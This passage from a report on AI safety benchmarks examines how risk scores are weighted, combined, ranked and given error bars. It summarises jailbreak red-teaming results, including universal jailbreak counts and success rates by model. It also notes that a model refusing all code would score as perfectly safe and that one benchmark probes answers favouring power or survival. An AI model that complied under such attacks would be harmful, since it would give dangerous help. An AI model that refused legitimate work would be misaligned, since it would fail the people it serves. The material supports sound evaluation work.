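This gives 1,000 for both models in the table and 0 for the perfectly safe one. The index's formula is easier to defend as a precaution, since a flaw the tests missed could do more damage in a capable model. But the right weight would then depend on how much the tests miss, which a dashboard user can't easily judge.

### Compensation between risks

The worst-case rule applies only to different versions of the same item. Above that level, the index averages scores, so good results still offset bad ones. In the worst-case view, Google's models score 97.2 on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but only 24.6 on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough that answers would be of practical use. Their score for the whole weapons category is 60.9, or B-. A user who doesn't open the category won't see that the models refuse the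 obvious requests and answer many of the more detailed ones.

Statisticians have argued for decades about compensation in country rankings, where high scores on some indicators offset low scores on others. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are about 2.1 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores by one point lifts its geometric mean to about 2.5, while the same gain lifts the second country's only to about 6.2. A geometric mean therefore gives a stronger incentive to improve the weakest results. It still allows some compensation, so a designer who wants none needs a different rule.

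The OECD points out that the weights in a mean determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, although people usually choose them to express importance. In the Systemic Risk Index, the company scores fit a pattern in which each category is worth a quarter of the total and the benchmarks in a category share its weight equally. Loss of control has only one graded benchmark, Advanced AI Risk, in which a model chooses between answers about wanting power, resources or survival. Harmful manipulation has eleven, including DarkBench, which tests whether a model flatters users or pushes its developer's products. A one-point gain on Advanced AI Risk therefore makes up for an eleven-point loss on DarkBench.

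Such details decide the order of xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Worst-case score | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Cyber offence | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Loss of control | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Mean of the categories (published) | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| Geometric mean of the categories | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Mean of all graded benchmarks | 50.6 | 53.1 |

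xAI is narrowly ahead in the published index, but Z.ai leads under both of the alternatives in the last two rows. The companies have different weaknesses, and a gap of 0.3 doesn't reveal that.

Means also don't account for interactions between indicators. The OECD notes that adding indicators makes sense only if the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the others. In its example, several air pollutants together harm plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. AI risks may interact similarly. A phishing campaign needs both a persuasive message and working malware, so the mean of a model's scores in those two categories could understate the danger if it helps with both.

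### Pairs that nobody can rank without weights

One response is to rank two systems only when every result puts them in the same order. Greenberg and colleagues define such an order for measurement trees with the same structure and summary functions, where one tree ranks at or above another only if its value is at least as high at every node. They prove that this is a partial ordering, so it never contradicts itself but may leave some pairs unranked.

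The Systemic Risk Index scores nine companies in four categories, which gives 36 pairs of companies to compare. The rule ranks 31 of these pairs, because one company does at least as well as the other in every category. Those 31 results would hold under any category weights, and a geometric mean or a minimum couldn't reverse them either. The five unranked pairs are xAI and Z.ai, OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI and Z.ai, Google and Alibaba, and Meta and DeepSeek.

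The full rule also covers the individual benchmarks within each category, and it then ranks only two pairs, OpenAI above Meta and OpenAI above DeepSeek. Anthropic has the highest score in all four categories but no longer ranks above any other company. It doesn't rank above even Mistral, which comes last overall, because Mistral scores 47.9 to Anthropic's 47.5 on a benchmark about approval ratings for political leaders.

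That seems too strict, because few people would let 0.4 points on one benchmark outweigh leads of more than 70 points on others. The partial ordering is most useful at a level where each node measures something a decision-maker cares about separately. At the category level, users can see from it that Anthropic's lead doesn't depend on the weights but xAI's lead over Z.ai does.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

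Averaging scores treats ten points on one benchmark as equal to ten points on another, which is hard to justify. The nine companies' scores range only from 40.5 to 47.9 on the benchmark about political leaders, but from 0 to 77 on SOSBench. Some benchmark designers avoid the problem by using only the order of the models on each test. HELM, for example, has ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against other models.

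Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that this creates a different problem. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

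- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B.

Win rates violate the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tests rank three models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie. Then a fourth model, D, joins. It does worse than B on all nine tests but beats A on three of them. A now has 16 wins and B has 19, so B takes the lead, although A and B compare with each other exactly as before. (The paper gives A 17 wins, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

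The Systemic Risk Index gives each model an absolute score and grade, so adding a nineteenth model wouldn't change the results for the first eighteen. But this approach assumes that points on different benchmarks are comparable.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing benchmarks are. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they searched for the set of weaker models that would most disturb the order of the top fifth if added. In more than half of these benchmarks, they could move at least one top model by at least half the length of the top fifth. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated random errors in the answer keys, with a different error rate for each test. Such errors shrink the differences between models on a test, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving that test less weight, so the experiment shows how far someone could change the ranking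 by choosing the weights.

On Open LLM Leaderboard, a benchmark with six rather different tests, weights that differed by no more than a factor of two could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs and move one model 45% of the way through the ranking. Across the seven benchmarks and three artificial ones, the ranking could change more when the models' relative results varied more from test to test. The correlation between this variation and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. For benchmarks that use win rates, the correlation was 0.61. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes would usually affect the ranking less.

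The Systemic Risk Index is fairly stable partly because most of its models perform similarly on the rewritten prompts and in the scenarios, and most companies perform similarly across all four categories. An index that added accuracy, price or energy use would probably be less stable, because those measures would correlate less with the safety results.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses HELM's results on 57 academic subjects to compare pairs of models by majority vote across measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. No ranking can agree with all three results. The team found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, though it searched through combinations of measures to find them.

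Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but Gordienko and colleagues' main point is that real measures may produce only some of them, which can make a consistent ranking possible. One helpful pattern resembles people's preferences about room temperature. Each person has a favourite and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction. If the models can be arranged in a single order that fits this pattern for every measure, majority voting on pairs of models gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such orders for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or 41%. Designers can check their own data for the pattern before deciding how to rank. Gordienko and colleagues also describe two other patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking, and majority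 voting may still produce one when none of the three is present.

### Testing the ranking

Designers can also recalculate the ranking under many reasonable choices and publish how far each system moves. The OECD does this for an index of technological achievement that covers 23 countries and eight indicators, including patents, internet use and schooling. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, South Korea ranks fifth. It rises to second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs, and falls to sixteenth when the weights stay equal but the mean is geometric. Finland, by contrast, ranks first under all five weighting methods and no lower than third under the three aggregation methods.

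The OECD recommends varying all the doubtful choices at once: which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, how to convert results to a common scale, and which weights and aggregation rule to use. Many times over, a computer picks a random combination and calculates the ranking, which gives each country a range of ranks. Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice, so the designers know which one they most need to defend.

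A simple summary is the average number of places that countries move:

average shift = (1/M) × Σ |original rank − new rank|

where M is the number of countries. Replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one moves the countries in the technology index by 3.0 places on average. Switching from average to worst-case scores moves the models in the Systemic Risk Index by only 0.6 places.

Even the published results are enough for a rough version of this test. Across the published average and the five replacements for it compared earlier, these models have the following ranks:

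| Model | Highest rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 5 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 13 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 18 | 18 |

A buyer could rely on the first and last rows more than on Qwen's exact position. A proper analysis would also vary the category weights and leave out one benchmark at a time, which might widen the ranges. The obvious one to leave out first is the only benchmark for loss of control, since removing it would remove the whole category.

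A ranking can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing, so the OECD puts a sound definition of the concept before any statistical check. The Systemic Risk Index includes a benchmark of legitimate security questions that a model *should* answer, but leaves it out of the grade. Mistral scores 98.8 on it and Anthropic 54.6, and in 34 of the 36 pairs of companies, the one with the better overall grade scores lower on this benchmark. Emmerson and colleagues exclude the benchmark because it doesn't measure the risk of cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe in that category. For a company that wants help defending its network, the excluded result may matter more than the grade.

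## How uncertain is a risk score?

The rank ranges for the Systemic Risk Index came from changing the scoring rule while treating every benchmark result as exact. But the results contain errors too, and each would have come out somewhat differently with other prompts, a second run or a different judge.

There are seven main sources of error, and more data of the same kind reduces only the first two.

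| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The test uses only some of the possible prompts | More prompts, written independently |
| A system answers the same prompt differently each time | More responses to each prompt |
| The human or AI judge misclassifies responses | Checking the judge against more careful verdicts |
| The system saw test items in training | New, unpublished items |
| The test measures something other than the harm | A different test, or data on outcomes |
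| The test leaves out some hazards | Tests for those hazards |
| The system changed after the test | Testing it again |

### Prompts and repeated responses

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 4% of its responses to 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of all similar ones, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the result is 4% ± 1.2 points. With AILuminate's full set of 12,000 prompts, the margin would be ± 0.35 points.

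This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Ghosh and colleagues allowed AILuminate's suppliers to write some prompts as variants of others. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 groups of ten near-copies, and the chatbot responded the same way to every prompt in a group, they would provide only as much information as 100 independent prompts, and the interval would widen to ± 3.8 points.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) introduces a publication on the statistics of AI tests, NIST AI 800-3. In it, NIST separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. For the wider population,

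variance of the failure rate = (B + W / k) / n

where n is the number of prompts and k the number of responses to each. B is the variance between prompts, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance within a prompt, because the system doesn't always answer it the same way. For the fixed set, B drops out. If B and W are equal and the failure rate is 4%, the 95% intervals are:

| Test | Fixed set | All similar prompts |
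|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one response each | ± 0.9 | ± 1.2 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten responses each | ± 0.3 | ± 0.9 |
| 10,000 prompts, one response each | ± 0.3 | ± 0.4 |

The last two tests cost the same number of responses, but new prompts are much more informative about the wider population. That is the population the hospital should care about, since its patients won't send the exact test prompts. (They may not send similar ones either, which is a separate problem.)

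NIST tried its methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It favours generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. These give narrower intervals than simple averages if their extra assumptions hold, and they separate the variation between questions (B) from the variation between repeated answers to the same question (W). For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each question more consistently in the tables set, but the questions in that set differed more from each other. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more by adding new questions to the tables set and by repeating runs on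 the fallacies set.

### Mistakes by the judge

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error in AILuminate. Several language models mark the responses, and people check only a small share of them. The measured failure rate depends on how often the judge errs in each direction:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-unsafe rate

The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge passes, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 2%, and the judge passes 5% of unsafe responses and flags 3% of safe ones. The measured failure rate is then 4.8%, and most of the flagged responses are false alarms because 98% of all responses are safe. Testing more prompts would make the 4.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

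Someone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-unsafe rate) / (1 − false-safe rate − false-unsafe rate)

The correction is sensitive to the false-unsafe rate, though. If that rate is between 2% and 4%, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.1%. People would have to check about 1,100 safe responses to measure a false-unsafe rate of 3% to within one percentage point.

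Human raters make mistakes as well. Three raters labelled each response in the data for training AILuminate's judges, and the majority decided the label. Ghosh and colleagues want clearer instructions and more raters per response. They also describe a project in which psychiatric experts from Stanford annotated responses about suicide and self-harm, to catch unacceptable ones that an average rater may miss. Collecting more labels from the same three raters won't reveal a warning sign that all of them tend to miss.

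### Errors that more prompts cannot reduce

A system that has seen the test items in training can score higher on all of them than its ability warrants. Ghosh and colleagues keep the official prompts confidential and hold others in reserve, to swap in and to check for signs of this. Secrecy helps, but a developer who can test repeatedly against hidden items still learns something from each score. McGregor and colleagues cite the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. After four years of competitions and about 10,000 evaluations, its makers suspected that entrants had fitted their systems to it.

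A test can also measure something other than the harm. In a pilot with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misinterpreted the request. A more capable successor might interpret it correctly and comply. AILuminate's prompts may also differ from what real users write. In a self-assessment, its developers list three ways to collect prompts from real use or the wider community, and report using none.

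An interval around a grade does not cover hazards that the test omits. AILuminate, for example, leaves out bias, long conversations and expert attackers. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* added standard tricks for getting round safeguards, and 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade than before, six of them by two grades.

Changes after testing can matter just as much. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists two models from the French company Mistral that were rated "Fair" alone and "Good" with a filter on their output. Under Ghosh and colleagues' rules, a tested system counts as untested once it has a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or buyer gives it. The hospital would almost certainly add its own instructions, so the grade would not cover the system it actually used.

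### How AILuminate turns a failure rate into a grade

AILuminate's twelve hazards fall into three groups:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- contextual: sexual content and specialised advice, which some applications may allow

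The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One asks directly, and the other knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

The judge combines the verdicts of several models so that no single company's model determines the result. Ghosh and colleagues keep its exact make-up secret, because a developer who had a copy could block every response it would flag and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

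The grade depends mainly on a ratio:

ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate

For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the higher of their two violation rates. The cut-offs are the same for each hazard and for the overall grade:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
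| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

Suppose the reference violates the rules 4% of the time and the hospital's candidate 5.5%, give or take 1.5 points. The candidate's true rate is between 4% and 7%, which is 1.0 to 1.75 times the reference's rate, so its grade is "Good" or "Fair". If that range is a 95% interval from a normal distribution, the candidate has about a 74% chance of being "Good" and a 26% chance of being "Fair". The committee would probably want to know that before choosing this chatbot over one with a secure "Good".

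Actual error bands are lopsided. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to pass as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe ones, and the true violation rate is more likely to be below the measured rate than above it. They report that an error band can span several grades and widens as a system's results get worse. The widening makes sense if a roughly constant share of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts is wrong. If a quarter are wrong, 40 such verdicts include 10 mistakes and 400 include 100.

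They add that the reference has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on the grades. That is true if the judge inflates every rate by the same proportion, because the ratio stays the same. It is less true if the judge flags the same share of everyone's safe responses. With the earlier error rates of 5% and 3%, and a reference whose true rate is 2%:

| System's true rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
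|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 0.71, Good |
| 8% | 4.0, Poor | 2.1, Fair |

Here the shared bias makes both systems look more like the reference than they are. The judge's bias might also differ between systems, for instance if it flags long refusals that mention a weapon, and then the reference wouldn't help.

The "Excellent" grade isn't protected in this way, because its cut-off is an absolute rate. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, a perfect system would miss the grade. None of the 15 systems in MLCommons' English list is "Excellent". Four are "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor".

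The ratio can also hide a high failure rate. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, lists each hazard's cut-offs as percentages. For indiscriminate weapons, "Poor" begins at 90.3%, so the reference's measured rate was a third of that, about 30%. A system could give violating responses to 45% of those prompts and still be "Good". The judge's false alarms may account for part of these rates, but a buyer who saw only the word "Good" would probably not expect a rate that high.

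The reference also changes, and Ghosh and colleagues expect it to improve over time. If its violation rate fell from 4% to 3%, the hospital's candidate, at 5.5%, would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without changing.

### Changes since the first version

MLCommons (2025) announced version 1.1, which added French, in February 2025. Its FAQ calls the benchmark v1.1, but its main page still lists the safety test as v1.0, with the same five grades and cut-offs as before. The main addition is the jailbreak test, which is a draft with anonymous results. The Chinese version is at the demonstration stage, and its scores are also anonymised.

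The French results help check whether a grade given in English carries over to another language. In English, Google's Gemma 2 9b is graded "Very Good" and Mistral Large with its output filter is graded "Good". In the French list, which MLCommons published under the same title, the two grades are reversed. All the systems in a list are graded against the same reference, so a difference between the references can't explain the change of order. The models, the filter or the judge may work better in one language than in the other. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*, which covers a joint test in ten languages, lists subjectivity in grading and translation as a limitation.

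The English list also consists of models from 2024, so it is of little use to a hospital choosing between current ones.

### How errors combine

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. If m results each have a standard error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then

standard error of the average = s × √[(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m]

If twelve hazard scores each have a standard error of 3 points and their errors are independent (r = 0), the average has a standard error of 0.9. If r is 0.5, it is 2.2, and if the errors are identical (r = 1), it is still 3. With r at 0.5, even a thousand hazards wouldn't bring it below 2.1. Errors from the choice of prompts are roughly independent between hazards, but a judge that is too strict on one hazard is probably too strict on most of them.

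Shared errors do less damage when the aim is to compare two systems, because they partly cancel:

standard error of the difference = s × √[2 × (1 − r)]

If each chatbot's score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4.2 points if the errors are independent and 1.3 points if their correlation is 0.9. A strict judge can therefore be a good guide to which of two chatbots is safer, even if it is a poor guide to how safe either one is. MLCommons relies on shared errors canceling in this way in its jailbreak test. According to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the same evaluator judges responses with and without attacks, to isolate the attacks' effect. The errors could fail to cancel if attacks that use role-play or coded text produce responses that are harder to judge.

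A maximum tends to pick out the result with the largest upward error. If three branches of a measurement tree all have a true value of 3 and a standard error of 1, their maximum will average 3.8. With twelve branches, it will average 4.6. CoRIx takes a maximum at its root, so small samples tend to push its scores up.

Worst-case aggregation has the same weakness. If a judge flags 3% of safe responses and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of five safe responses 14% of the time. The item would then count as a failure even though the system never misbehaved on it.

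An estimate of expected harm is a product of several inputs, so their errors multiply. If each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of sixteen when they all go in the same direction. Errors in the same direction are a real possibility when one expert supplied all four inputs.

### Intervals for scores and ranks

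A tester can report each source of error in a score separately. For the hospital's candidate, a tester with 12,000 prompts might write that the measured rate is 5.5%, that the choice of prompts could move it by 0.4 points either way, and that the judge's mistakes could put the true rate anywhere between 2.5% and 5.7%. A single "± 1.5" would suggest that the errors are symmetrical and that more prompts would reduce them all. The tester would have to list untested hazards separately, because they don't belong in the interval.

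Ranks need intervals as well. Suppose four chatbots answer the same 1,000 prompts, and A fails on 3.0%, B on 3.6%, C on 4.2% and D on 7.0%. If each chatbot had answered its own random set of prompts, the difference between A and C would be 1.2 ± 1.6 points, a range that includes zero. D is clearly the worst, so it ranks fourth, but A, B and C could each rank anywhere from first to third.

Because the models answered the same prompts, a tester can get a narrower interval by counting the prompts that only one of them fails. Say A and C both fail on 28 prompts, only A fails on another 2, and only C fails on another 14. The difference is still 1.2 points, but its interval is now ± 0.8, so A is better than C on prompts like these. If B still can't be distinguished from A or C, the ranges of possible ranks become first to second for A, first to third for B, and second to third for C.

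With many systems, it is easier to resample the prompts by computer. The computer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and ranks the systems on that draw. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of a system's ranks is its interval. The tester should draw prompts that are variants of one another as a group. The tester can also vary the judge's error rates from draw to draw; without this, the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

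Testing every pair of systems in a long ranking requires a stricter threshold than a single comparison, because some pairs can look different by chance. Even if all the models in the Systemic Risk Index were equally safe, seven or eight of their 153 pairs would be expected to look different at the usual 5% threshold.

### BenchRisk: scoring the benchmarks

Statistical intervals don't show whether a benchmark's makers took sensible precautions against leaks, bias or misunderstanding. McGregor and colleagues address this with BenchRisk, a benchmark of benchmarks that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They studied 26 benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with the 196 precautions mentioned earlier.

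The failure modes affect five qualities. Correctness concerns bias in the results, consistency concerns random variation, and comprehensiveness concerns coverage. Intelligibility is whether users understand the results, and longevity is whether the results stay valid.

Experts give each failure mode a severity from 0 to 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, as if the failure were certain, and each precaution reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a fraction that the experts also estimate. The benchmark earns credit for the risk it has removed:

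credit = original severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts such runs, and the experts judged that this reduces the likelihood of the failure by 70%, so AILuminate receives a credit of 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3), or 0.56. McGregor and colleagues add up the credits for each quality and convert the total to a scale from 0 (no known risk removed) to 100 (all known risk removed).

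| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande (language understanding) | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |

These are the results for the top two of the 26 benchmarks and for two more typical ones. All but the top two score 28 or less for longevity, mostly because academics publish their data so that others can repeat the work, which also lets developers train on the test. No benchmark scores above 59 for comprehensiveness, and 16 define their task too broadly to cover it and do nothing to address the problem.

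BenchRisk gives AILuminate a high score for consistency, 81, even though AILuminate's makers warn that an error band can span several grades. BenchRisk gives credit for precautions and doesn't measure the errors that remain, so a benchmark with nearly every listed precaution can still be too imprecise for the hospital's decision.

The exact numbers are also uncertain because the severities and reductions are expert estimates, and the formula assumes that each precaution removes its full share of whatever risk the others leave. BBQ was the benchmark on which the five raters agreed only moderately, and most of their disagreements came from mistakes or subjective judgements.

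AILuminate is one of three benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk, and the team analysed it second, after its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that starting with them may have biased the list. The team had more time to find precautions taken in the early benchmarks, which favours those benchmarks, but also more time to find faults in them. AILuminate's 13-point lead over the next benchmark may well be real, since it was built for purchasing decisions and most of the others weren't. An independent team could test this better by starting from a different benchmark.

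Evidence that BenchRisk predicts anything is so far very limited. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly AI systems overtook people on seven of the benchmarks. AI systems took longest on the one with the highest longevity score, but the researchers consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion. They want benchmark makers to score their own benchmarks in future, without having to provide evidence. Although the makers know their own procedures best, they also have the most to gain from a high score.

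## When does a single comparative score help, and when does it mislead?

An AILuminate grade can be wrong by more than one step, but it may still help the hospital's committee, which has to pick a chatbot with or without it. Whether a single score helps depends on how the committee would otherwise decide and whether the score rates the system the committee is choosing.

### The case for one score

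A single score helps when buyers don't have time to read detailed test results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, created a rating called RiskRubric after security chiefs repeatedly described approval bottlenecks, waiting engineers and risk decisions based on guesswork. At launch, it covered more than 40 models, with monthly updates. A hospital's security officer can't read the transcripts for 40 models every month, but can look at 40 letter grades in a few minutes. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, adds that without such ratings, developers are tempted to use whichever model is most popular or powerful. Without a rough grade, buyers may therefore use no safety evidence at all.

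Comparison also needs a common scale. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. If two vendors each report that their new chatbot resists attacks twice as well as their old one, the hospital still doesn't know which new chatbot is more resistant.

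Public grades may put pressure on companies that do badly, because an F fits in a headline more easily than 37 separate findings. The stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to create "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives to neglect safety.

People combine results even when nobody gives them a rule. Suppose chatbot A fails on 2% of medical prompts and 20% of attacks, while chatbot B fails on 4% and 8%. A doctor on the committee prefers A and the security officer prefers B. They may agree on every result and still disagree about how much each kind of failure matters. A is the better choice only if a percentage point of medical failures counts more than six times as much as a point of failures under attack. To write a rule, they would have to choose a weight, which colleagues could then challenge and the committee could apply to the next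 chatbot.

### What three published scores rate

The first version of RiskRubric rates AI models using automated attacks and public information about each model. One indicator tests whether crafted prompts make the model ignore its restrictions, another compares its answers with trusted references, and a third checks for leaks of personal data. Indicators like these feed into six weighted "pillars", which produce a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

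*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a second version that also covers AI agents and the servers that connect models to tools. Several organisations will run their own tests under a shared method, and a confidence index will depend on how many of them contributed to a score. That number is useful, but if the index counts only testers, it will be the same whether their results agree or not.

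The AI Safety Index grades companies in six domains. Seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators, such as safety policies, benchmark results and answers to a company survey, and each reviewer decides how much the indicators count towards each domain's grade. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can read the evidence but can't reconstruct how it led to a grade such as C+.

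FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) rates the safeguards around particular models by testing them with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round those safeguards. The attacks combine 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, with 1,000 combinations generated at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They carry harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

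Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have been too expensive. Each attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 others. The survivors faced all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak. The headline score is the estimated cost of finding one by random search:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
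|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gaps are far too large to come from the random choice of attacks. For randomly chosen attacks, the 95% intervals for the success rate are 50 to 80 in 1,000 on Grok and 11 to 28 in 1,000 on Gemini. Where the result was zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 in 1,000.

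The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the language model that Timm and colleagues used to judge responses misses many jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests before the judge was likely to report 75%. The real figure could be lower, because the judge may miss fewer of the responses to very effective attacks. But an attack that works on half of all requests for help with explosives would worry most people, and this score doesn't count it at all.

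### Different objects, different rankings

RiskRubric grades models one at a time, so it has no ranking of companies to set beside the other two. The Systemic Risk Index by Emmerson and colleagues does rank companies. The table uses its worst-case scores:

| Provider | AI Safety Index (company conduct) | Systemic Risk Index (models' responses) | FAR.AI (one model's safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
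| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Google | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 7 | Not tested |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | Not tested |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | Not tested |
| xAI | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | Not tested |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | Not tested |

The first two rankings disagree on 7 of the 36 pairs of companies, and six of those pairs include xAI or Meta. xAI does badly in the AI Safety Index partly because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which doesn't directly affect a test of how Grok responds to prompts. Meta gains from publishing a safety framework, which doesn't help its Llama models respond safely to dangerous requests. The reviewers also say the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

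Both tests included Grok 4.5, so the contrast between xAI's third place and its last place at FAR.AI needs another explanation. The rewritten requests and scenarios in the Systemic Risk Index aren't designed to defeat safeguards, so Grok may refuse a reworded request fairly often and still comply under a purpose-built attack. The hospital can learn more about ordinary use from the first result and more about determined misuse of the chatbot from the second.

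Scores meant to rate the same property of the same model can conflict. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fourth for resistance to common attacks, with 93.21 points. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* list it as the riskiest of 26 models, because 492 of 1,385 attacks (36%) succeeded. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports success rates of 2.74% for single prompts and 24.68% for attacks that continue over several turns.

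These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, since each company used its own attacks. 0DIN also varies the number of attacks by model, and it tried 1,683 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Settings matter too. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. F5 and Cisco also sell AI security products, so they have an interest in how buyers see these risks. A hospital that looked at only one of the three sources couldn't tell how much its answer depended on which one it chose.

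Similarly, a score that averages several benchmarks can hide a low result on one of them. For its previous edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks. Grok-4 scored only 0.40 out of 1 on HarmBench but at least 0.92 on the other four, so it averaged 0.84. On AIR-Bench, another collection in the institute's evidence, Grok-4 averaged 0.40. Reviewers who saw both averages at least knew that they conflicted.

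### When the score changes but the system doesn't

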